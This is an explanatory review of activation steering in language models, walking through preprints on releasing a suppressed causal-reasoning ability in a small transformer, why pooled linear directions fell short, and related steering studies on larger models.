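# Nonlinear and multi-site interventions for releasing suppressed behaviour in language models

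## What is a suppressed behaviour, and what does a linear intervention do?

Activation steering methods change what a language model does by editing the numbers it computes while it runs, without retraining it. One use is to release suppressed behaviour. A behaviour is suppressed when a model does not produce it by default in the case at hand but can produce it, as shown by some change to the model's input or internal numbers. Releasing it means making it appear by editing those internal numbers, without teaching the model anything new. The usual edit adds a single vector, which is not always enough. Xun (2026) reported in *Located but Not Releasable* that, in one small model, such vectors fell well short at a place where copying in the numbers from another run had worked.

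### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes the steps in a transformer, the usual architecture of current language models. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens and gives each one an index in a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table turns each index into a vector, and the model adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. After the last layer, a matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and a sampling rule picks the next token. The model appends that token to the text and runs again.

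A language model keeps a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer has two parts that update it: attention, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. In the equations in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026), each part takes a normalised copy of the vector (one rescaled to a standard size), computes something from it, and adds the result to the original. Anything an edit adds to the residual stream at one layer therefore carries forward to later layers.

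Activations are the values that these vectors take in a particular run. Llama 2-7B-Chat, the model in Braun's experiments, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position, so a prompt of 100 tokens has 3,200 combinations of layer and position where someone could intervene. A site is a layer or set of layers, together with a set of token positions.

### Lacking an ability and not showing it

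A model may fail at a task because it never acquired the ability, in which case no prompt or edit will release it. It may also have the relevant information in its activations but not use it to compute the answer. Or the ability may work in one context and switch off in another.

Switching by context is the easiest of these to demonstrate because it takes only two prompts. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares a model's probability of producing a particular word, which it can plainly produce, with and without an instruction not to. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) describes a less obvious case in a small transformer that answers questions about cause and effect. The prompt contains observational data, which show how two quantities vary together, and the question asks what happens to one quantity if somebody sets the other to a given value. In some test cases, the correlation and the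 causal effect have opposite signs. The model's answers follow the correlation when the observational data are in the prompt, but the causal behaviour appears when those data are zeroed out.

Since this model answers in numbers, partial release is measurable. Take the slope of the answers, meaning how much the answer changes per unit of the quantity that somebody sets. Call it s_same in the suppressed run, s_zero in the released run and s_p after an intervention. The release rate is then

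R = (s_p − s_same) / (s_zero − s_same).

If the suppressed slope is −0.4, the released slope is 0.6 and the slope after an edit is 0.1, then R = 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.5, so the edit has restored half of the difference.

It is harder to show that a model lacks an ability than to show that the ability is suppressed, because a failed search for a prompt or an edit that brings it out shows only that the ones people tried don't work.

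### Adding, projecting, mapping and transplanting

The most common edit replaces an activation h at the chosen site with h + λv, where v is a fixed vector and the number λ is the dose. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula with indices for the layer and the token position, both of which the experimenter chooses.

The vector is usually a difference in means, computed by subtracting the average activation of runs that do not show the behaviour from the average of runs that do. In a simplified example, each activation consists of two numbers, and two prompts, P and Q, each have a suppressed run and a released run.

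| Prompt | Suppressed run | Released run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0, 1) | (5, 5) | (5, 4) |
| Q | (2, 1) | (3, 5) | (1, 4) |
| Mean | (1, 1) | (4, 5) | (3, 4) |

The difference-in-means vector is v = (3, 4). Adding it at λ = 1 to the suppressed activations moves P to (3, 5) and Q to (5, 5). These are the same two points as the released activations, but each prompt has landed where the other should be. Matching the averages therefore doesn't guarantee that an individual prompt reaches its own released activation.

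There is still a good argument for this vector. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) proved in *Representation Surgery* that, of all edits of the form Ah + b that bring the mean of one group to the mean of the other, a shift by the difference in means makes the smallest average squared change to the activations. The theorem does not establish whether the model will behave differently afterwards.

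Projecting out a direction removes a component of the activation instead of adding one. Let u be v rescaled to length 1, here (0.6, 0.8). The edit replaces h with h − (u·h)u, where u·h measures how far h extends along u. For Q's suppressed activation (2, 1), u·h is 2 and the result is (0.8, −0.6). For P's released activation (5, 5), u·h is 7 and the result is the same. Because it makes different activations identical, projection suits erasing a distinction better than inducing a behaviour. Singh and colleagues give the example of toxicity, where making a model unable to distinguish toxic from harmless text does not make it prefer harmless text.

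Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the length of v matters when one adds it, whereas projecting it out depends only on the line through v. An experimenter who succeeds with both operations has evidence for two related claims, but needs a further argument to combine them into one claim about "the" direction.

Vector addition and projection are both special cases of the affine edit, which replaces h with Ah + b for some matrix A and offset b. Addition sets A to the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and b to λv; projection sets A to I − uuᵀ and b to zero. Other choices of A allow edits that adding a single vector cannot make. In the example, flipping the sign of the first number and then adding (5, 4) correctly takes P to (5, 5) and Q to (3, 5). But many affine maps fit two points in a plane, and most of them would be wrong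 for a third prompt. At the width of Llama 2-7B-Chat, v has 4,096 numbers and A has almost 16.8 million. Braun describes the resulting trade-off between a simple edit, which may be unable to express the required change, and a flexible one, which can fit the training examples but fail on new ones.

A transplant, also called activation patching, replaces the activations at a site with those from another run of the same model, without averaging. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the experimenter runs the model on an altered input, copies in one layer's activations from the run on the original input, and checks whether the original behaviour returns, repeating this for each layer. If the behaviour returns, the site carries enough information to restore it. A transplant needs a run in which the behaviour already appears, so it is better suited to finding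 a site than to controlling a model in use. It is equivalent to adding to each activation its exact difference from the released run. In the example, P receives (5, 4) and Q receives (1, 4).

A pooled direction loses the differences between token positions. Suppose P and Q were two token positions in one prompt instead of two prompts. Pooling would average over them and give both (3, 4), when one needs (5, 4) and the other needs (1, 4).

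### Three meanings of "linear"

Writers on steering use "linear" in at least three senses, and a result that holds for one need not hold for another. The word can mean that the edit is an affine function of the activation, so the same matrix A and vector b describe it for every input. It can mean that the edit moves activations along a straight line. It can also mean that the behaviour changes in proportion to the strength of the edit.

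An edit that uses a per-instance direction can be linear in one sense but not the other. Xun computes such a direction by running the same prompt with and without the evidence that suppresses the behaviour, then subtracting the averaged activations. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses a similar prompt-specific difference in language models, alongside an average of that difference over other prompts, with both rescaled to the same length. For any one prompt, the edit shifts the activations along a line. But the line changes from prompt to prompt, so in general no single matrix and offset reproduce the edit.

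Vogels and colleagues move the activation at each layer along a fixed direction and compute the dose from the activation itself. They choose the largest dose that keeps the result within the normal range of activations from prompts that show the behaviour. Their formula for the dose contains a square root, so the edit is not affine. Even though its direction is fixed, the edit counts as a nonlinear intervention if that term covers any edit whose direction or size depends on the activation in a way that no single matrix and offset can express.

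| Edit | One affine function for all prompts? | Moves activations along a straight line? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a fixed vector | Yes | Yes |
| Projecting out a direction | Yes | Yes, by an amount that depends on the activation |
| General affine edit | Yes | Not in general |
| Per-instance direction | Not in general | Yes, a different line for each prompt |
| Fixed direction, dose computed from the activation | No | Yes |

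The table has no column for whether the output changes in proportion to the dose, because that depends on the whole model. Even the simplest edit does not produce a proportional response. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed difference-in-means steering in a simplified model and checked their predictions on eleven language models. As the dose rises, the probability of the target concept mostly follows an S-shaped curve, while the probabilities of most individual tokens rise to a peak and then fall. At very large doses, the output no longer depends on the prompt.

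Normalisation accounts for that last effect. Suppose we add λ(3, 4) to Q's suppressed activation (2, 1) and divide the result by its length, a simple stand-in for what a transformer does before each step. This gives about (0.89, 0.45) at λ = 0, (0.71, 0.71) at λ = 1 and (0.62, 0.79) at λ = 10. The values approach (0.6, 0.8), the direction of the steering vector alone, whatever the starting point. Attention and the feed-forward networks add further curvature. A straight-line edit should therefore produce a curved or flattening dose–response, and this is weak evidence about the shape in which the model stores the behaviour.

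### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. It grew out of work on word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" roughly equals the step from "man" to "woman". Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) trace early steering research to this assumption in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*. If a concept is a direction, adding that direction to the activations should strengthen the concept. This method needs only a modest set of contrasting examples and leaves the weights unchanged. Refusal is a well-known example. Researchers reported in 2024 that it depends largely on one direction, though later work found more structure.

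The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is that all features are linear directions. This is almost certainly false, since researchers have found features that lie on circles and other curves. The weak form is that some features are linear directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue that the weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not among the "some". They counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. Many of these papers cite the hypothesis to justify linear tools without testing it in the case at hand.

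Their remedy is to tie every such claim to a particular model, location, feature and dataset. A transformer trained on the board game Othello shows why the feature matters. Linear classifiers reading its activations reached only 62–75% accuracy at telling whether a square held a black or a white piece, but 99% at telling whether the piece was "mine" or "yours". The location matters too. The main theoretical arguments for linear structure apply to the last layer, whereas experimenters tend to find steering most effective in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. The hypothesis therefore makes a single direction sensible to try first, but doesn't guarantee that one will work at a given site.

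### Reading information and using it

The Othello classifiers are probes, which are small models, often just a weighted sum w·h + b, trained to predict a property from activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information in a readable form, but not that later layers use it. In the example above, if everything after the site depended only on the second number, a probe could still read some property perfectly from the first, even though editing the first would not change the output. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish whether a representation has formed, which probes can test, from whether the model uses it, which requires an intervention to test. Probe accuracy alone cannot show that a behaviour is suppressed.

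A probe's weight vector w is also not a steering vector, though both are lists of the same length. Yao and colleagues show that the two respond differently to a change of coordinates. If we measure the first coordinate of the activations in units one-tenth as large, its values grow tenfold. The first entry of a steering vector also grows tenfold, but the probe's first weight must shrink to a tenth to give the same reading.

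An edit can also work at a site where one method of reading activations fails to find the answer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports vectors that steer a model effectively even where the logit lens does not reveal the answer. The logit lens applies the model's final output matrix to activations from earlier layers.

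## What happened when linear directions were tested under preregistered criteria?

Xun's result comes from two preprints. The first, *Evidence-Type Competition*, reported that a small transformer suppresses an ability and traced where in the model the suppression takes effect. The second, *Located but Not Releasable*, tried to release that ability with linear directions. Xun preregistered the second study in full, fixing every threshold and the wording of every possible verdict before the relevant data existed.

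### The task

The model has 25.7 million parameters, less than 1/250 as many as Llama 2-7B-Chat. Xun trained it on artificial worlds instead of natural language. A world is a set of variables and the equations that connect them, and each test world has 5 to 12 variables. Three of them, Z, X and Y, set a trap:

X = 0.9·A·tanh(Z) + noise

Y = −0.9·B·tanh(Z) + C·tanh(X) + noise

A, B and C are positive numbers that differ between worlds, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Z raises X and lowers Y, while X raises Y.

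Consider a world with A = 1, B = 2, C = 0.5 and no noise. When tanh(Z) is 0.8, X is 0.72 and Y is about −1.13. When tanh(Z) is −0.8, X is −0.72 and Y is about 1.13. Y therefore falls as X rises in observed data. But changing X from 0 to 1 while holding Z fixed affects only the term with C, and Y rises by 0.5 × tanh(1), or about 0.38. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. In one test world that Xun plots, the correlation between X and Y is −0.86, but setting X one unit higher raises Y by about 0.53.

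The model's prompt can contain two kinds of record. Observational records list the values in a world without intervention, and intervention records list the values after someone sets X. The model must then give the value of Y at a new setting of X, and Xun measures the slope of its answers over several such settings. Slopes between −0.05 and 0.05 count as flat. Otherwise, the answer for that world is correct if the slope has the same sign as the true effect, and reversed if it has the opposite sign. Xun averages over eight random draws of the records because a few noisy records can lead even a perfect reader to the wrong answer.

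### Evidence that the model suppresses an ability

Xun trained three versions of the model with the same recipe but different records in the prompt. The version that received only intervention records was correct in 41 of 50 test worlds. The version that received both intervention and observational records was correct in 18, and 19 were reversed. The version that received only observational records was correct in 7, and 29 were reversed.

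These scores alone don't demonstrate suppression, because they come from models with different training. The version trained on both kinds of record might never have learned to use the intervention records. Xun therefore erased the observational records from that version's prompts. The slopes of its answers then averaged 0.56 of the true slopes, up from a slightly negative average, so it could compute the causal effect. Doubling the intervention records from two to four while keeping the observational records didn't help, and the model still answered correctly in 18 worlds and in reverse in 19.

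Xun attributes this habit to training that rewarded it. Most training questions concerned pairs of variables without the trap, for which the correlation gave the right sign. Training on a larger share of interventional data made the model respond more strongly to changes in X, but the sign of the response still followed the correlation.

Two further tests varied the number of observational records and their content. Each test compares the same worlds across its conditions.

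| Observational records in the prompt | Correct | Flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of records (37 worlds)** | | | |
| One | 31 | 5 | 1 |
| Two | 22 | 12 | 3 |
| Four | 17 | 9 | 11 |
| **Content of four records (33 worlds)** | | | |
| From the same world | 16 | 8 | 9 |
| From another world | 21 | 6 | 6 |
| From the same world, with correlations scrambled | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| All zeros | 25 | 7 | 1 |

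Suppression grows with the number of records. Two records mostly flatten the model's response, and four often reverse it. In the lower half of the table, records full of zeros do little harm, so the format alone is not enough to cause the suppression. Records from another world do some harm, though their correlations are irrelevant to the question. The world's own records appear to do the most, but their extra effect over foreign or scrambled records fell just short of statistical significance (p of about 0.07 to 0.08), so 33 worlds are too few to determine how much the correlation itself contributes.

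Xun also retrained two of the versions at 0.93 billion parameters, and the difference in reversal rates survived. The version with both kinds of record reversed 14 of the 44 worlds in which it gave readable answers, while the version with only intervention records reversed 3 of 50. But the larger intervention-only model was correct in just 14 worlds and flat in 33, so there was much less ability that could be suppressed. The larger model with both kinds of record reversed 6 of 17 worlds that the small one had reversed, about the number expected by chance. Two small models trained from different random starts had largely agreed on which worlds they reversed. Xun did not repeat the later experiments at the larger size.

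### Finding the site

To locate the suppression, Xun transplanted activations into runs on the reversed worlds, one layer at a time, from runs where zeros replaced the observational records. Xun scored each transplant by the release rate.

The model has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7. Transplants at the positions of the observational records gave release rates of 1.01 to 1.04 in layers 0 to 3, 0.81 to 0.92 in layers 4 to 6, and exactly 0 in layer 7. Transplants at all the other positions gave rates no higher than 0.36. This first scan covered only eight worlds, but a model trained from another random start gave similar results on 17 worlds, with rates at the positions of the observational records of 0.94 to 1.04 in layers 0 to 6 and 0 in layer 7.

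The exact zero probably reflects the architecture, because nothing after the last attention step can carry information from the observation positions to the position where the model writes its answer. The high rates in the earliest layers are also unsurprising, because replacing those activations is close to erasing the records from the prompt. The results for layers 4 to 6 are more informative, since they show that most of the suppression still depends on the observation positions when few layers remain.

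In a narrower search, Xun ranked individual attention heads (units that work in parallel within each layer) and feed-forward parts on one group of worlds, then transplanted the best eight together on another group. The release rate was 0.20 (95% confidence interval −0.43 to 0.67), which was not significantly better than that of a random set. The suppression may be spread over many components, but the final test had only eight usable worlds, too few to rule out a compact set.

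The second preprint repeated the localisation under preregistered criteria. Xun excluded worlds where the difference between the released and suppressed slopes was 0.05 or less, because the release rate is meaningless when the slopes barely differ. Only 48 of 608 worlds (7.9%) were eligible. In these worlds, the best site reached a release rate of 0.889. Two paired comparisons also favoured the observation positions in the middle layers, by 0.563 and 0.854, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. The site therefore passed its test, though on a selected group of worlds. The result shows only that changing these activations is sufficient for release, and Xun does not claim that it is necessary.

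### From a transplant to a release pipeline

Xun then wanted a procedure that, unlike a transplant, could decide for itself when to act and could make do with a single direction. It had four steps:

1. A detector reads the activations at the site and estimates whether the prompt needs an intervention. It compresses the activations to eight numbers and applies logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum into a probability. The pipeline goes on only if this probability passes a threshold, so the detector acts as a gate.
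2. In a contrast run, the model processes the same prompt with the observational records set to zero.
3. The difference between the two runs gives a direction. The gated test used one direction fixed during calibration, and a later test computed a new one for each prompt.
4. The procedure adds the direction to the activations at the site, and the model produces its answer.

Xun tested the pipeline on 50 worlds unlike those in training. The true effect was positive in 23 of them and negative in 27, the same split as in a test set from the first preprint. Xun had adapted that test set from CLadder, a published causal reasoning benchmark based on textbook diagrams.

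The negative effects made these worlds difficult. Every training world had a positive effect, and the model had learned to answer that raising X raises Y almost regardless of the evidence. It gave the wrong sign in 25 of the 27 negative worlds.

### Intercept and slope

Xun measured this bias by fitting a straight line across the worlds:

predicted effect = a × true effect + b.

The predicted effect is the slope of the model's answers within one world, as before. The regression slope a is how much the predicted effect changes with the true effect from world to world, and the intercept b is the effect the line predicts when the true effect is zero. A perfect model would have a = 1 and b = 0.

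Before any intervention, the line's slope a was 0.824 and its intercept b was 0.382. For a world with a true effect of 0.3, the line predicts 0.63. For a true effect of −0.3, it predicts 0.13, which has the wrong sign because the positive intercept outweighs the model's response to the evidence. Xun's main criterion for a successful release was an intercept of 0.08 or less.

This bias cannot come entirely from the observational records. In the first preprint's CLadder test, the version trained with only intervention records also had a positive intercept, 0.233, and gave the wrong sign in 24 of 27 negative worlds. Xun then retrained the models on effects of both signs, which removed the intervention-only version's bias on worlds like those in training but not on the CLadder worlds. An edit that fully undid the influence of the observational records might therefore still have missed the threshold.

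### The gate did not open

During calibration, the detector gave no false alarms on the validation worlds and caught half of the cases where it should have fired. The lack of false alarms was weak evidence, because Xun had only 40 calibration worlds, split into groups of 24, 8 and 8.

On the 50 test worlds, which were the cases Xun had built the pipeline for, the gate fired in 0 of 2,400 generations, so the pipeline left the model unchanged. On worlds like those in training, where the model needed no intervention, the gate fired in 6.9% to 7.3% of generations, above the preregistered limit of 2%.

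The pipeline failed three of the five criteria. The intercept stayed at 0.382, the gate fired too often on familiar worlds, and the model still gave the wrong sign in 25 negative worlds, above the limit of 14. The two passes provide little evidence about release. One required the regression slope to stay stable on the test worlds, which was almost certain when the pipeline had changed nothing. The other required little damage on familiar worlds.

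The limit of 14 sign errors is also less demanding than it looks. In the first preprint, a model trained by the same recipe from another random start made 13 such errors with no intervention. The number of errors therefore varies considerably between training runs, and the release tests used only one trained model.

Xun at first attributed the failure to the added direction, writing in the study's log that it disturbed the model without helping it. Xun corrected the log after records of individual generations showed that the pipeline had never added the direction on the test worlds. The preprint recommends reporting how often a gate fires on the inputs that matter, because ordinary calibration scores can look excellent even when the gate does not fire on those inputs.

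### The direction was also too weak

Because the gate had never opened, the test could not show whether the direction would have worked. Xun registered an amendment and ran a second test without the gate, adding a per-instance direction to every prompt at a dose of 0.5 or 1. A control condition always added the fixed direction instead.

| | No intervention | Dose 0.5 | Dose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept (threshold: 0.08 or less) | 0.382 | 0.311 | 0.264 |
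| Regression slope | 0.824 | 0.677 | 0.572 |

The intercept moved in the right direction but remained more than three times the threshold. For the world with a true effect of −0.3, the regression line at full dose predicts 0.09, so the sign is still wrong. The number of negative worlds with the wrong sign fell only from 25 to 21. The slope also fell, by almost the same proportion as the intercept, so the model's predictions followed the true effects less strongly.

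Computing a new direction for each prompt added almost nothing over the fixed direction. The average gain per world was 0.027 at half dose and −0.020 at full dose. The intercept was still about 0.18 above the threshold. The model performed no worse on familiar worlds, so general damage is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

Xun describes the response to the dose as a plateau. The second half of the dose did lower the intercept less than the first half (0.047 versus 0.071). But the experiment tested no dose above 1, so the claim that a larger dose would not have closed the gap is extrapolated from three points.

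The amendment had defined three main outcomes in advance: a successful release, no adequate release, and something in between. The result was no adequate release. Under the same rules, Xun then had to cancel a planned follow-up experiment, which would have made sense only if one of the doses had worked.

### What Xun concludes, and the independent evidence

Xun concludes that linear directions, whether fixed or computed for each prompt, cannot adequately release the behaviour at this site and at this level of detail. Transplants had worked at the same site, so a wrong choice of layer would not explain the failure. Xun suggests that the linear form of the edit may be the bottleneck, but limits this claim to vectors added to the residual stream at a single site. Xun names nonlinear and multi-site interventions as the obvious next candidates but tests neither.

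These are preprints by a single author about a very small model on a synthetic task. Xun treats the specific numbers as facts about this model and only the general pattern, in which localisation succeeds and release fails, as a candidate for wider application. Nobody appears to have published a replication or a reply. A replication would take little compute, since all the experiments in the second preprint took 4.22 GPU-hours, and Xun has released the code and the records for each world. A third preprint, *Causal Structure is Inducible but Functionally Decoupled* (Xun, 2026), reports a similar result in a different model, though it is not independent support because it is by the same author. Causal structure built into that model organised its internal routing, but editing the structure left the answers almost unchanged.

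The closest independent test concerns arithmetic signs in much larger models. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied solutions in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but gets the rest of the calculation right. They tested five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, 4×4 determinants and integration by parts. In each model, they identified a few late layers that contribute most to the sign and subtracted a single "minus" direction there. They fixed their predictions before scoring the held-out cases, and 23 of 29 were correct.

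The direction worked in four of the five models, to very different degrees. On held-out solutions with a wrong minus sign, it changed the sign in 13 of 14 integration errors by Llama-3.3-70B, and in 24% to 70% of errors by Qwen, Gemma and Mistral-Small, depending on the model and task. In Phi-4, it changed only about 4% on either task, even though the readouts located the decision in the late layers at least as clearly as in any other model. A random direction of the same size changed the sign in 1 of 923 cases across the whole experiment, so the successes did not come from simply disturbing the model.

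An edit can change a sign without releasing a correct computation. In Llama, the same edit also broke 131 of 138 determinant solutions in which the minus had been right, so the direction evidently represented "minus" rather than "the correct sign". Phi-4's resistance may have an explanation other than nonlinearity, since about 15 of its layers contribute to the sign and the wrong sign typically leads the right one by a wide margin. Even when Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the dose for each case, only about half of the signs changed.

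The study by Agarwal and colleagues supports Xun's broader point that finding where a model makes a decision does not guarantee control over it. It does not reproduce Xun's more specific result, because Agarwal and colleagues found their layers by reading activations, whereas Xun had shown by transplant that changing the site could restore the behaviour. They also tried copying in average activations from correct solutions, but this repaired almost none of the errors either.

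## What does that failure rule out?

Xun's experiment is too narrow to support the claim that the whole family of linear directions falls short at this site. Xun tried only one way of choosing a vector, at two doses, on one set of worlds. The preprint's formulas and tables are also consistent with several other explanations for the shortfall.

### What pooling removes

The transplant gave each observation position its own new activation. The vector was a difference between averages over positions, and Xun's formula for adding it has no position index, so every position at the site received the same vector.

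Without the averaging, the addition would have been a transplant. If h_same and h_zero are one position's activations in the suppressed and released runs, then adding their difference at dose 1 gives

h_same + (h_zero − h_same) = h_zero.

If we do this at every position of a single layer, the model continues from exactly the transplanted activations. *Evidence-Type Competition* released nearly all of the behaviour with transplants at single layers, so a purely additive edit works on those worlds. Xun limits the claim about the whole linear family to a "resolution", and the claim can therefore only be true if that word means one vector for all positions.

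Averaging across positions can remove the entire signal. Suppose that each activation is a single number. In the suppressed run it is 1 at the first position and 5 at the second, and in the released run it is 3 at both. The differences are +2 and −2, which average to 0, so the pooled direction is 0 and adding any multiple of it changes nothing. Adding +2 at the first position and −2 at the second makes both activations 3, as in the released run.

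Real differences will seldom cancel completely. If n positions have differences d_i with average d̄, then

Σ|d_i|² = n|d̄|² + Σ|d_i − d̄|².

The first term on the right is the part a pooled direction keeps, and the second is the part it omits. Pooling keeps 8/10 of the total for differences of +3 and +1, and none of it for +2 and −2. Xun does not report this share, but the two runs needed for each per-instance direction are enough to compute it. A large share would not prove that pooling is harmless, because later layers might depend on the small part it omits.

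There is some reason to expect pooling to lose information in this task, because a correlation depends on which values of X occur with which values of Y. Shuffling the values between records destroys the correlation but doesn't change the average of the vectors entering the first layer, so a pooled direction computed there would be the same for both prompts. By the middle layers, attention has mixed information across positions, so the average may reflect some of the correlation. Pooling might also explain why computing a new direction for each prompt barely helped. If averaging removes most of what distinguishes the prompts, the new directions will all be close to the fixed one.

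However, *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes pooling by averaging over a response's tokens as the standard summary, even though it collapses the variation between tokens into one direction per layer. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), vectors averaged over all tokens outperformed vectors computed from the last token alone, apparently because information about the language is spread over the whole sequence. Switching languages may need much the same shift at every position, but undoing the effect of particular records may not.

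A linear edit can also vary by token position without a second run for every prompt. *SHIFT* (2026), a steering method for generative flow transformers, averages differences over pairs of prompts, such as "an elephant" with and without "in cyberpunk style", but not over token positions, so each token gets its own vector. Doing the same in Xun's model would require matching positions between prompts, which is awkward when worlds have different numbers of variables.

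### Other shared vectors

Using one vector for all positions can be useful in principle. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) analyses a single attention head, which computes a weighted average of the values at the positions it can read. Each position's weight depends on how well its key matches the query of the position doing the reading. Keys and values are both linear functions of the activations in the paper's setup.

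Their equations imply that adding the same vector to every position in a block shifts the block's values equally and multiplies its weights by a common factor, before the head rescales all its weights to sum to 1. This cannot change which record within the block gets the most weight, but it could reduce the head's total attention to the block, which could plausibly release a behaviour that observational records suppress.

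Zhu and Zhu proved that, for one head and one query, a single shared vector can exactly reproduce the effect of adding tokens to a prompt under certain conditions. But the match can become harder to preserve for other queries as the number of positions grows, and in their experiments it was generally less accurate with more positions. The theorem concerns added tokens rather than erased records, and it does not extend to a whole model. It does mean that if one shared vector fails, that is little evidence about the others. Xun used the difference between averages and did not optimise a vector for its effect on the answers.

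### Adding at several layers

Adding differences is equivalent to transplanting only when intervening at a single layer. Xun's formula adds the direction at every layer in the site, and the best site in the localisation test combined layers 2 and 3. A transplant at layer 3 overwrites whatever the layer 2 transplant changed there, whereas an addition at layer 3 adds to the effect of the layer 2 addition.

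Suppose that an activation is 1 at both layers in the suppressed run and 3 at both in the released run, and that the first layer passes it on unchanged. Adding the difference of 2 at the first layer raises it to 3, and adding 2 again at the second raises it to 5. A transplant gives 3, because it replaces the activation with its value from the released run. At a dose of 0.5, each addition would be 1, and the two together would also give 3.

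Real layers transform their input, so we can't tell from this example how far the additions overshot in Xun's model. Overshooting might still explain part of the drop in the regression slope at full dose. An experimenter can avoid the problem by editing a single layer, or by computing the second difference after the first edit.

### The dose curve

Xun reports the intercept b and the regression slope a at each dose but does not calculate their ratio. It is about 0.46 every time: 0.382/0.824 without intervention, 0.311/0.677 at half dose and 0.264/0.572 at full dose. The regression line can be written as

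predicted effect = a × (true effect + b/a),

so it crosses zero at a true effect of about −0.46 whatever the dose. For any weaker negative effect, the line still predicts a positive one. The vector scaled the line down by about 18% at half dose and 31% at full dose, without reducing the bias relative to the response.

The same shrinkage can explain why sign errors fell from 25 to 21. Xun counted an error only if the prediction was more than 0.05 from zero. A prediction of 0.07 with the wrong sign shrinks to just under 0.05 at full dose and drops out of the count, although its sign is still wrong. In a paired comparison of the answers before and after the edit, one world became correct and one became incorrect, so most of the drop of four probably came from predictions moving close to zero rather than to the right side of it.

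The predicted effects shrank by different factors in different worlds. Among the 23 worlds with positive effects, the correlation between predicted and true effects was 0.63 before the intervention and 0.33 at full dose. Uniform scaling would have left the correlation unchanged. The vector therefore seems to have weakened the model's responses and made them less accurate.

Curves that fit the three measured points can also differ greatly at higher doses. If each further half-dose has two-thirds of the effect of the one before, as the second did, the intercept levels off near 0.17. If the intercept instead keeps falling at the rate seen between doses 0.5 and 1, it reaches 0.08 at a dose of about 3.

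However, a higher dose could lower the intercept without releasing the suppressed behaviour. If the ratio of intercept to slope stayed at 0.46, an intercept of 0.08 would go with a slope of about 0.17, and the model would have lost four-fifths of its response to the true effects. Xun similarly writes that a larger dose would trade slope for intercept. This is a better argument against raising the dose than the supposed plateau, although it is also an extrapolation.

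Results from larger models suggest that Xun's maximum dose of 1, which corresponds to the natural length of the pooled difference, is low. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* tested vectors for putting verbs into the past tense in Qwen and for translating English into Spanish in Llama. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the activations of the two runs. They achieved 54% and 82% of the effect of replacing the final token's activations at the chosen layer and all later ones. When shortened to the natural length of that difference, they achieved less than 2%.

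The parallel is loose, because a one-layer transplant did almost nothing in those two models. Experiments with very long vectors also need controls. In Qwen, three other directions derived from task activations worked at least as well as the intended one at the same length, and even a random direction had some effect.

### Was the threshold within reach?

The 50 worlds in the final test are almost certainly the CLadder worlds from *Evidence-Type Competition*. Both sets have the same split of positive and negative effects, and on each the unedited model makes 25 sign errors on the negative worlds and has a similar intercept (0.386 and 0.382). *Evidence-Type Competition* also describes a second CLadder set of 45 worlds, five for each type of diagram, which is consistent with the calibration worlds. Xun began with 45 and removed five that overlapped with the test set, leaving 40 worlds of eight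 types.

In the second preprint, Xun treats a large intercept as a pull towards the observational answer, but in *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun attributed it to training only on positive effects, which fits the figures better. The intercept was near zero in the version trained only on observational records, but 0.233 (95% confidence interval 0.195 to 0.269) in the version trained without them. After retraining on both positive and negative effects, intercepts were still about 0.21.

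Removing the influence of the observational records would therefore probably have left an intercept well above 0.08. The vector's result at full dose, 0.264, falls inside the confidence interval for the version that never had such records. The vector lowered the intercept by 0.118, nearly four-fifths of the 0.149 gap between the two versions. That fraction is not a release rate, because the version without the records has different weights and a much lower regression slope (0.21, against 0.57 for the edited model). The comparison still suggests that the distance to 0.08 is a poor measure of how much of the suppression remained.

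Among the models with a reported intercept on these worlds, only the version trained solely on observational records meets the threshold, and it does so by giving nearly the same response whatever the true effect is. To guard against this kind of success, Xun's gated test also required the regression slope to change by no more than 0.10. In the test without the gate, the full dose changed the slope by 0.25.

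Neither preprint gives an intercept for the transplant. Xun scored the transplant by its release rate on 48 selected worlds, and the vector by its intercept on the 50 CLadder worlds. The edit, the worlds and the measure all changed between the two tests, so we cannot attribute the difference in results to the edit alone.

Some of the test worlds may have contained little suppressed behaviour to release. In a preliminary test on 50 worlds, Xun found that replacing the observational records with zeros did not measurably change the slope in 39 of them. Xun does not say in the preprint whether the edit was tested on the same 50 worlds. If it was, even an edit that perfectly imitated erasing the records would have barely changed most of the answers.

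A single run could determine whether the threshold was reachable. The model would answer the questions for the 50 worlds with the observational records set to zero, and the intercept of those answers would measure the effect of complete release. The ungated experiment already processed these zeroed prompts to compute its directions, and the whole experiment took about 0.15 GPU-hours. If the intercept is above 0.08, no edit that merely undoes the effect of the records could have passed. If it is below 0.08, the vector's failure is much more informative.

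### The case for Xun's conclusion

Xun limits the claim to the tested site and resolution, and the evidence supports that narrow claim. Pooled differences at doses up to 1 did not bring the intercept close to 0.08, and they made the model less responsive.

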